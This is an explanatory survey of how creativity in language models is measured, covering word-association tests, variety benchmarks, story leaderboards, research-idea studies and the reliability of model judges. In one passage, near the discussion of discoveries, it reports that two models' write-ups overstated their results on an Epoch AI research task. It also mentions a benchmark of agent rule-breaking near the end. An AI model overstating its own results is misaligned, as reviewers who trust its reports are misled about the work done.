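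The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always represent the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in this range, where a slightly different success rate could move the horizon by many minutes. Its 5-minute lead over o3 may therefore reflect a very small difference in reliability.

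## Scoring novelty and variety by formula

The standard definition of creativity, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012, comes from psychology and requires output to be both new and fitting or valuable. The philosopher Margaret Boden adds that it must be surprising. For example, a bicycle lamp's serial number is new, because no other lamp has it, and useful, but it isn't surprising.

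Novelty is the easiest of these qualities to put into a formula, because a program can compare a text with other texts.

### New compared with what

A tester can compare a model's output with three things:

- Existing text: has anyone written this before?
- Other people's answers: how many people would have responded to the same request in the same way?
- The model's own other answers: does it write much the same thing every time?

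The story about Ruth's lamp might do well on the first comparison, because probably nobody had published its sentences before. For the second, the tester would have to ask people to write catalogue stories about the lamp. The story does badly on the third, because most of the twenty responses had much the same plot.

The choice of comparison text affects what researchers conclude about models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, reviewed 82 papers and found that studies comparing output with web text report benefits from larger models, while studies comparing a model's responses with one another report declines as models get larger. Both can be true, since a larger model may write sentences that nobody has written before and still tell the same story every time.

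### Ten unrelated nouns

Psychologists introduced the Divergent Association Task (DAT) in 2021 to test people. The test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program usually scores the first seven valid words, so one or two spelling mistakes don't invalidate the response.

The program looks up a vector for each word, a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "shoes" and "soccer", have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two words is 100 × (1 − the cosine of the angle between their vectors), so a cosine of 0.2 gives a distance of 80. The score is the average distance across all 21 pairs of the seven words, and it usually falls between 50 and 100.

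*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people. The largest comparison since then, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average of the higher-scoring half of people. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues say their results support OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 is more creative than its predecessor. However, GPT-4-turbo, a later version, scored lower than GPT-4.

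The models also repeated themselves. GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70%, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. This repetition doesn't lower the score, because the program scores each list separately. A model could give the same ten words every time and still get a high average score. So the DAT measures only how far apart in meaning the words in one answer are, not novelty in any of the three senses above.

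In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared them with 26,585 people. Larger models scored higher on the DAT, but the gains shrank as the models grew, and the same happened when the models wrote plot summaries for films. The quadratic curve fitted to the DAT scores peaks at roughly 95 billion parameters. This isn't good evidence that the largest models do worse, because every quadratic curve has a turning point and the researchers had to estimate the sizes of the commercial models.

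### Random words and a cue

A person or a model can get a high DAT score without considering what the words mean. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew ten nouns at random from the dictionary database WordNet and scored them as a DAT answer. No family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature. Chen and Ding (2023) had also found that random nouns generally scored highest.

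This is probably less of a problem when people take the test, because they can't easily draw words at random from a dictionary, and their DAT scores correlate with their scores on other creativity tests. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues checked whether models were listing arbitrary words by comparing their scores under the DAT instructions with their scores when asked simply to "make a list of 10 words". Every model scored higher with the DAT instructions. This is decent evidence that models follow the instructions, but it doesn't remove the objection, because a model's default list is not a random draw from a dictionary.

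Nakajima and colleagues' conditional version of the test, the CDAT, adds a cue word. The ten nouns must still differ from each other as much as possible, but each must also be associated with the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash began its list with "fragmentation", "diversity", "harmony" and "whole". The program calculates novelty as before, and appropriateness from how close the words are to the cue. A model qualifies only if its average appropriateness over 539 cues is significantly higher than that of random nouns. The researchers then rank the qualifying models by novelty.

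All 15 models qualified. Small, fast models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally ranked highest. Larger models, such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to stay closer to the cue and vary their words less. By contrast, Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models did better on the ordinary DAT, at least up to a point.

The ranking depends heavily on the threshold, which is very low. Nakajima and colleagues calculated that about eleven lists would be enough to distinguish even the least distinctive model from random nouns, and they had more than 500. A model could probably qualify by putting two or three related words in each list and filling the rest at random, and the random words would raise its novelty score. Plotting novelty against appropriateness is more informative. Some small models and some large ones are on the frontier of that chart, meaning that no other model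 beats them on both qualities.

The choice of word vectors also affects how models rank. Nakajima and colleagues tried four kinds. Three ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, but the fourth, taken from a model called BERT, gave a ranking that was not significantly related to the others.

### Counting different answers

To measure variety across repeated answers, a tester first has to decide when two answers are different. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of responses by hand and trained a small model to make this judgement. On 100 new pairs, it agreed with them 79% of the time.

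NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. It reports the number of different responses among ten, called *distinct*, and a second score, *utility*, which also takes quality into account. A repeated idea adds nothing to utility. Later responses count for less, on the assumption that the user has an 80% chance of asking for another after each response.

For example, suppose a model writes five stories about the bicycle lamp. The first, second and fourth are about a power cut, the third is about a lost dog and the fifth is about a night race. Their quality scores out of ten are 8, 9, 6, 8 and 7. There are three different stories, so *distinct* is 3. The weights for the five positions are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and 0.41, which add up to 3.36. Only the first, third and fifth stories count:

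utility = (1 × 8 + 0.64 × 6 + 0.41 × 7) / 3.36 ≈ 4.4

If all five plots had been different, the same quality scores would have given a utility of 7.7.

Here are some of the results for 20 models, with ten responses to each prompt:

| Model | Distinct (out of 10) | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
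| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family often gave less varied responses than smaller ones. The smallest Llama model gave more than twice as many different responses as the largest, but they were bad enough that its utility score was lower. A tester therefore needs to measure both variety and utility.

Zhang and colleagues also answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their eight sets of answers were more varied than those of most models. They all worked or studied at the same university, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

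Some of the prompts have little to do with creativity. One asks the model to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, which tests random choice, and another asks for the best car to buy in 2023, where a user might be happy to get the same answer every time. A model with a low score may still be able to give other answers. Variety improved when the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one.

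*Distinct* does not measure how often each idea comes up. A model scores 3 if it writes the power-cut story three times and two other stories once each, but also if it writes two stories twice each and a third once. Semantic entropy differs between the two cases. The tester groups responses by meaning, adds the probabilities of the responses in each group to get the group's probability *p*, and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*. If the five responses are equally likely, the first case scores 0.95 and the second 1.05. Five different stories would score 1.61, and five versions of the same story would score 0.

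Researchers first used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations, because a model that gives many different answers to a question with one right answer is probably guessing. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) apply semantic entropy to tasks with many good answers, such as solving practical problems with everyday objects. At each step of the model's solution, they sample ten possible continuations and group those that mean the same.

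Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with people's judgements of which of two models had the broader range of ideas. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, semantic entropy scored 0.56, the similarity of text vectors scored 0.49, and measures based on shared words scored between 0.34 and 0.37. The advantage is moderate, and the test covered only three models and 50 problems. Semantic entropy didn't rise steadily with model size or with newer releases, which is consistent with the NoveltyBench results. Incoherent answers can also be varied, so they use model judges to assess separately whether the solutions work.

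### Overlap with existing text

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which scores how original a text's wording is by comparing it with text already on the web. A search program called DJ Search finds web passages that match parts of the text exactly or almost exactly. The less of the text these matches cover, the higher the score.

A simpler measure of the same kind is n-gram novelty, the share of a text's *n*-word runs that don't occur in a given collection of text. The last sentence of Ruth's story, "By morning, three neighbours had asked where she bought the lamp", has eleven words and therefore eight runs of four words. If two of these runs occur in the collection, the sentence's novelty is 6/8, or 75%. But scrambling the words would probably raise the score to 100%.

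*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested this kind of measure against 8,618 judgements by expert writers who closely read passages by people and by models. The writers judged about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not to be creative. Creative expressions were nonetheless more common among those with high novelty, so a tester could use the measure to narrow a search, but not to decide which text is more creative. In text by openly available models, but not in text by people, more novel expressions also tended to fit their context less well.

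### The Artificial Hivemind

If different models produce the same ideas, a user can't get more variety by switching between them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested for this overlap by giving models from many developers 100 open-ended requests from real users. The main results cover 25 models, each of which responded to every request 50 times. The researchers turned each response into a vector and measured the similarity between responses by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

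Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases in a description of iPhone cases. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", but this is weak evidence that different developers' models are converging because the two models are related.

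Interpreting a similarity of 0.8 requires knowing how similar two responses with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues gave a figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, but most such pairs answer different requests, and in a revised version they call the figure only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, and responses from the least similar models in the original study were hardly more alike than responses with different ideas.

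Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in their own test of 15 newer models. They dispute only what the figure means.

In the study's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and Jiang and colleagues saw one cluster of responses about a river and another about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each response compared time to. Among responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the responses were, if anything, more concentrated than it suggests. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

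Neither study shows that models are less varied than people on these requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and many might do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but dropped the answers because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Variety also depends on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't change significantly. A developer can therefore raise some measures of variety by rewording the prompt alone.

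### Performance on unusual requests

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed measuring creativity as the quality of a model's work on unusual inputs and outputs, the "long tail" of a distribution. They define creativity as novelty multiplied by quality. A 0.1 increase in quality therefore raises creativity by 0.09 on a request with a novelty of 0.9, but by only 0.03 on one with a novelty of 0.3.

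The proposed score q@Tail is a model's average quality on the most novel part of an existing benchmark, for example the top quarter. Novelty is measured by the share of four-word runs that don't occur in the Pile, a large collection of text for training models. This share is calculated for each request and for all the tested models' responses to it, and the responses' average is then combined with the request's share.

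On a creative-writing benchmark, rankings of 26 models based on the two most novel fifths of the requests had correlations of 0.39 and 0.33 with the creative-writing ranking on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. Rankings based on the other three fifths had correlations between 0.06 and 0.15.

The same pattern appeared on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This extends the finding beyond writing but makes it less likely that the score measures creativity in particular. Models that do well on unusual science questions may simply be better models, and LM Arena's creative-writing ranking closely follows its overall ranking. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't separate creativity from general ability.

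Another problem with q@Tail as a measure of creativity is that it uses the same novelty figure for every model's response to a request. A response that is more original than other models' responses therefore gets no credit for its originality unless the quality score happens to reflect it. q@Tail mainly measures how well a model handles unusual requests.

### What a higher temperature does

A higher temperature should bring both more novelty and more mistakes. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that as temperature rose, GPT-4's DAT score increased and it repeated words less often. At a temperature of 1.5, its average was higher than 72% of people's scores. But since random words score highest on this test, a higher score may only mean that the words were more random.

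The effect of temperature also differs between models. Chen and Ding found that random sampling and higher temperatures could raise the scores of the models they tested, except GPT-4, but made the results less stable. Nakajima and colleagues found no consistent trend on the DAT. On their version with a cue word, novelty rose more with temperature in several small models than in some large ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it stayed fairly flat. Combining novelty with appropriateness seemed to become harder at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, 68 of GPT-4's 539 lists were invalid.

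Wang and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off in four open models on a mixture of benchmarks. An automatic grader scored quality:

| Temperature | Novelty | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.447 | 0.506 |
| 1.5 times normal | 0.495 | 0.428 |
| Twice normal | 0.610 | 0.222 |

Doubling the temperature raised novelty by 37% but lowered quality by 56%. Multiplying average novelty by average quality gives a rough estimate of creativity as Wang and colleagues define it. The result is 0.23 at the normal temperature, 0.21 at 1.5 times normal and 0.14 at twice normal. Scoring novelty alone would have reversed this ranking.

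## Judging stories, ideas and research results

A formula can count how many of a model's word sequences or plots are new, but it can't measure whether a story is good. Psychologists usually ask experts to judge that.

### Experts without a rubric

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published the Consensual Assessment Technique, a method for rating how creative a set of works is. Several experts in the field, such as poets for poems, rate the same works independently, without a rubric or a definition of creativity. The researcher then checks whether their ratings agree. If they do, the average rating serves as the measure of creativity, because experts who never conferred have presumably noticed the same thing.

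Averaging the ratings of several experts can give a reliable score even if the experts don't agree closely. If the ratings of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* experts' ratings has a test reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where 1 is perfect. With a correlation of 0.4, the test reliability is 0.67 for three experts and 0.87 for ten.

If experts learn a rubric before judging, their agreement may only show that they learned it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a dataset made this way. Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours calibrating on a shared rubric, then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair of texts stayed in the dataset only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better one and the scores were at least a point apart. The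 resulting test items are clear, but agreement on them is high partly because the pairs that experts disagreed about were discarded.

### Stories by models and by professionals

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of models with professional authors, combined Amabile's method with the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a test for people. It introduced 14 yes-or-no tests for a finished story, grouped under Torrance's headings of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten creative writers applied them to 48 stories. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories, depending on the model. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

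Hemingway-bench, a leaderboard by Surge AI, has newer judgements from expert writers, who made more than 5,000 comparisons between pairs of texts without knowing which model wrote each text. Because both texts in each pair came from models, the leaderboard can show which model these experts prefer, but not whether any model writes as well as a professional.

Surge AI set up this evaluation in response to LM Arena, where users often vote after a few seconds and, in the company's view, favour confident prose and polished formatting. Surge mentions stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. The company sells expert judgement, so it has an interest in finding quick votes inadequate, but it is probably right that a hurried reader would miss this kind of inconsistency.

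### EQ-Bench Creative Writing

Expert writers are slow and expensive, and the best-known creative-writing leaderboards use model judges instead. One of them, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, has 32 prompts that test things like humour, romance and spatial awareness, and its judge is a Claude Sonnet model, according to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026).

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which used the benchmark to test a training method, describes how version 3 works. A model responds to each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7, which gives 96 texts. The judge first marks each text on its own against a rubric. It then compares texts by different models on the same prompt, and the results give each model a rating like a chess player's.

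In a comparison, the judge has to name a winner on each of nine criteria and show the margin with one to five plus signs. The criteria are:

- believable characters
- interest and originality
- writing quality
- coherence
- following the prompt
- world and atmosphere
- avoiding clichés
- avoiding showy vocabulary
- avoiding needless metaphor

At most two of the nine criteria concern novelty, and one is instruction-following. For its own tests, *Rubric Curriculum RL* chose the overall winner by adding up the plus signs, so a story that wins on originality by the full five signs loses 8 to 5 to a rival that is one sign better on each of the other eight criteria.

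The benchmark includes some precautions against known biases of model judges. The judge compares each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever text comes first. The software also cuts every text to 4,000 characters, so that longer stories don't win by length alone. As a result, the judge isn't shown the end of a longer story, and a bad ending can't affect the comparison.

Ratings of this kind are purely relative. On the Elo scale used in chess, a model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of comparisons. The judge can't declare a draw, so one story wins even when both are dull. A top rating therefore doesn't show that a model's stories are creative by any outside standard.

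The ratings also follow general ability quite closely. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* reports a correlation of 0.77 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench matched its expert writers' preferences as little as 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

Another story benchmark, by Lech Mazur, requires each story to include ten given elements, such as an object, a setting and a motivation, in 600 to 800 words. Eight questions about craft make up 60% of the score, and ten questions about how well the story uses the elements make up 40%. The formula averages the square roots of the marks and squares the result, so one very low mark lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. But originality is only one of the eight craft questions, so a story with 1 out of 10 for originality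 and 9 for everything else would still score 8.1.

Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and keeps only results up to August 2025, for 50 models. The benchmark has since switched from scoring stories out of ten to comparing them with each other, and the new ratings can't be combined with the old scores.

### Imagined creatures

A single overall mark doesn't show which parts of a text are new. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) tried to measure this directly by asking models to imagine a creature from another planet. The psychologist Thomas Ward gave people the same task in 1994. Most of their creatures had two matching sides, legs and a central nervous system, and creatures invented by professional science-fiction writers were much the same. Ward proposed that people who invent a new member of a category reuse the features of members they already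 know.

AlienBench scores a described creature on ten features: symmetry, senses, movement, body plan, covering, reproduction, metabolism, communication, habitat and cognition. Three model judges mark each feature 1 if it differs in kind from what is typical on Earth, and 0 if it doesn't or if the description doesn't mention it. For example, six legs score 0 because the creature still walks, while rolling scores 1. The sum, from 0 to 10, is the Ward Departure Score.

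Ten models wrote 30 descriptions for each of six prompts. The baseline prompt asks for a detailed description of a creature on an alien planet. Another asks for a creature as different as possible from those on Earth, and a third specifies a planet with ten times Earth's gravity. A hundred people also answered the baseline prompt.

| | All six prompts | Baseline | As different as possible | High gravity |
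|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.55 | 6.88 | 8.74 | 3.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5.42 | 4.56 | 9.31 | 1.24 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.41 | 5.16 | 9.42 | 2.38 |
| Qwen3.8 | 5.23 | 4.54 | 9.81 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.14 | 4.26 | 9.82 | 2.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.97 | 3.18 | 9.87 | 2.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.84 | 3.99 | 8.68 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.72 | 3.20 | 9.19 | 4.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.36 | 3.07 | 9.61 | 2.31 |
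| GPT-6 Luna | 3.28 | 2.16 | 8.82 | 0.34 |
| People | – | 1.93 | – | – |

The small model Ministral ranks first and GPT-6 Astra second to last, so this ranking doesn't follow general ability. A low score also doesn't mean that a model can't invent strange creatures. GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 2.16 to 8.82 when the prompt asked for something as different as possible. The baseline prompt doesn't ask for that, so a model that describes a furry animal with four legs has done what the user wanted. Most of the differences between models therefore seem to reflect what they do by default. When the prompt explicitly asks for something different, all the models score above 8.6 and the test hardly separates them.

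Longer descriptions also have an advantage. A text about a scaly creature with six legs that feeds on radiation scores 1. If the writer adds that it reproduces by spores and shares one mind with its colony, the score rises to 3, although the writer may have had the same creature in mind all along. Ministral's descriptions were about twice as long as Grok's. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen treat length as part of what they measure because human writers also decide how much effort to put in. They also report departures per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). On that measure, Grok and Llama 4 Maverick lead with 0.60, and Ministral has 0.36.

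This makes the comparison with people hard to interpret. The participants were online workers who received about £1.14 each and typically spent 11 minutes, so they had good reason to be brief. Their average of 1.93 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.57 to 2.31, which includes GPT-6 Luna's baseline score.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores. When Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen reworded the prompts, a model's score typically changed by 1.2 points, slightly more than Ministral's lead over Grok. They warn, with good reason, against using the score as a measure of general creative ability. The judges don't assess whether a creature makes sense, though short, sturdy legs might be the better idea on a planet with crushing gravity. They count a hive mind as a departure even if the model took it from old science fiction. A model also loses no points for repeating itself, as in the test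 with ten unrelated nouns.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Research ideas are harder to rate than stories, because nobody knows yet whether they work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of ideas from researchers and a language model. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each on ways of prompting language models. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing wouldn't reveal the source. Without being told the source, 79 researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 10.

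The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, which is close to the middle. The agent, by contrast, produced 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted only those it ranked highest.

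Many of those 4,000 ideas were similar to each other. Si and colleagues discarded an idea if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, which left only about 200. They chose this threshold after reading pairs of ideas, but it may be too strict. Each late idea was compared with thousands of earlier ones, so even a small rate of false matches would remove many ideas that were actually different.

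The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked how often the second half agreed with the first about which ideas belonged in the top quarter and which in the bottom. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same check on finished papers submitted to a large conference gave 72%.

To find out whether the ratings predicted anything, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each received a random idea on a topic of their choice, 24 of them from the agent and 19 from people, and spent about 100 hours on experiments and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores of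 the same ideas at both stages:

| | People's ideas, on paper | People's ideas, carried out | Agent's ideas, on paper | Agent's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas lost their lead and ended up below the researchers' ideas on all four measures. With only 43 projects, that final difference isn't statistically significant, but the agent's scores fell further than the researchers' did, and that difference is significant on every measure.

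The main difference was the information reviewers had. When they saw only the written ideas, they often assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote about an idea from the agent, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments, almost all reviewers considered the actual results. They also noticed missing comparisons with older methods and heavy computing requirements, which hardly anyone had mentioned before.

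The agent also proposed studies that were too expensive to run. A reviewer liked one of its ideas partly because native speakers of several languages would assess the results. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human assessment. Researchers dropped human studies from six of the agent's ideas in this way, but from none of the people's ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the agent's scores still fell significantly more than the people's.

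The fall in novelty is the strangest result, because the methods had not changed. Perhaps a full paper makes it easier to see how much an idea resembles earlier work. Or perhaps reviewers give higher novelty scores to ideas that excite them, since the two scores had a correlation of 0.72 in the first study. Either way, a proposal's novelty rating depends on more than the idea itself. Proposal scores also only weakly predicted scores after the work was done, and among the agent's ideas, those that had seemed most exciting tended to do worse.

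The two studies used one model from 2024 and one kind of research, so newer models may well have better ideas. Rating proposals would still be a problem, because a proposal's writer can promise an impressive result without having to achieve it.

### Discoveries as evidence

Testing models on mathematics is one way round this problem, because a proof is either correct or not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz wrote that month that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

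A correct solution to an open problem is better evidence of novelty than a rating, since a reviewer may call an idea new only because they don't know the earlier work. (The problem could still have an old solution that everyone has forgotten.) A correct solution is also better evidence of value, at least if mathematicians wanted the problem solved. But correctness doesn't show that the solution is surprising, which Boden also requires of creative work, because a model might solve a problem by applying standard techniques that no expert had tried. Mathematicians would still have to rate how surprising the proof is.

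A count of discoveries also leaves out the failures unless the developer reports them. Here the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. Without that percentage, readers couldn't distinguish this model from one that had needed a million problems to reach the same figure of 372.

In the same month, Epoch AI published a test with a very different result. Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a reviewer who read only the write-ups would have overrated the work. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their performance is weak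 evidence of an ability to invent one.

These findings are compatible. Someone who had tried OpenAI's model on just one of the 4,000 problems would probably have seen it fail too. Epoch AI's comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because it compares them with a human method already known to work and leaves out the researchers who looked for a better method and didn't find one.

In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models each make 100 attempts to improve a program that trains a small language model. Changes that helped stayed in the program, and the model undid the rest. The study measured value as the share of all changes that helped, so failures counted too.

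To assess novelty, the researchers used Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to their creator and ideas that are new to the world. They measured the first kind in two ways, by comparing the exact values a model tried and by comparing only which settings it tried to change. For example, if a model doubles the learning rate, which controls how fast the program learns, and then triples it on the next attempt, the second attempt is new when comparing exact values but not when comparing settings.

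| Model | Changes that helped | New exact values | New settings or combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 96% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 24% | 96% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 91% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 23% | 90% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 84% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 96% | 22% |

GPT-5.5 had the most successful changes but explored the least. In 64 attempts, it changed the same settings as in the previous attempt, once for 13 attempts in a row. DeepSeek V4 Pro explored more but kept returning to settings it had already tried.

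Models that tried more new settings tended to improve the program more, with a correlation of 0.79, though with only six models this falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). Across all the models, new settings made up 37% of attempts but brought 63% of the improvement. Timing may partly explain this. A model is bound to try more new settings early on, when the program is still easy to improve, and Zhao and colleagues observed that most models went back to familiar settings later. They didn't test whether making a model explore more would help it.

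Their measure of ideas that are new to the world is weaker. An idea counts as new unless the model's written reasoning credits a particular paper, project or other source. Four models scored between 85% and 94%, but a model that borrowed ideas without naming their sources would score just as high. The other two models' full reasoning wasn't available.

In all three cases, people chose the problem. But much of the creativity in research lies in finding a question worth asking, and solving a set of problems doesn't show whether a model could have come up with them itself.

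*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from model agents with papers that people wrote in 2026. The proposals matched the papers on problem and motivation many times more often than on approach or research plan, so the agents seem fairly good at guessing what researchers will find worth studying. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' ideas were less varied than people's and relied heavily on combining existing work.

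But matching published papers is an odd measure of creativity, since the most original question would match none of them. The agents' choice of different approaches is not necessarily a fault either, because some of those approaches may be better than the human ones. The 43 projects showed that reading the proposals is a poor way to find out which.

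## How far the graders can be trusted

Most scores for stories, ideas and subtle instructions come from a model judge or from people's opinions. A bias in the grader can look like a difference between the models being tested.

### How a model judge works

A model judge works from a prompt that describes the marking task. It usually either marks one response or picks the better of two.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used the first method on short stories. In each prompt, they told the judge to be objective, defined one quality, such as surprise, and explained what each mark from 1 to 5 meant. The judge had to return a mark, a justification of at most 30 words and a short quotation from the story as evidence. They sent a separate request for each of eleven qualities so that a mark for one wouldn't affect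 the next.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used the second method. They prompted the judge to compare two responses on six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and to ignore their order and length. The judge wrote a short explanation and then named the better response. Comparing responses directly can separate two good ones that would both get a 5 if scored separately.

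### Checking a judge against people

To check a judge, testers have people mark the same responses and count how often the verdicts match. This figure can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people and a judge decide whether each of 100 replies from the bicycle shop's chatbot is friendly:

| | People: friendly | People: not friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: friendly | 84 | 6 |
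| Judge: not friendly | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 replies. But a judge that called every reply friendly without reading it would agree with people on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here both sides call 90% of the replies friendly. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). They actually agree 88% of the time, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that always answers "friendly" gets 0. If both sides called half the replies friendly, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

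When one verdict is very rare, a few disagreements can push kappa to zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports kappas slightly below zero for kinds of rule-breaking that hardly ever occurred, although the judge and the human graders agreed on most cases. A tester who wants to know whether a judge notices failures needs a sample with many failures.

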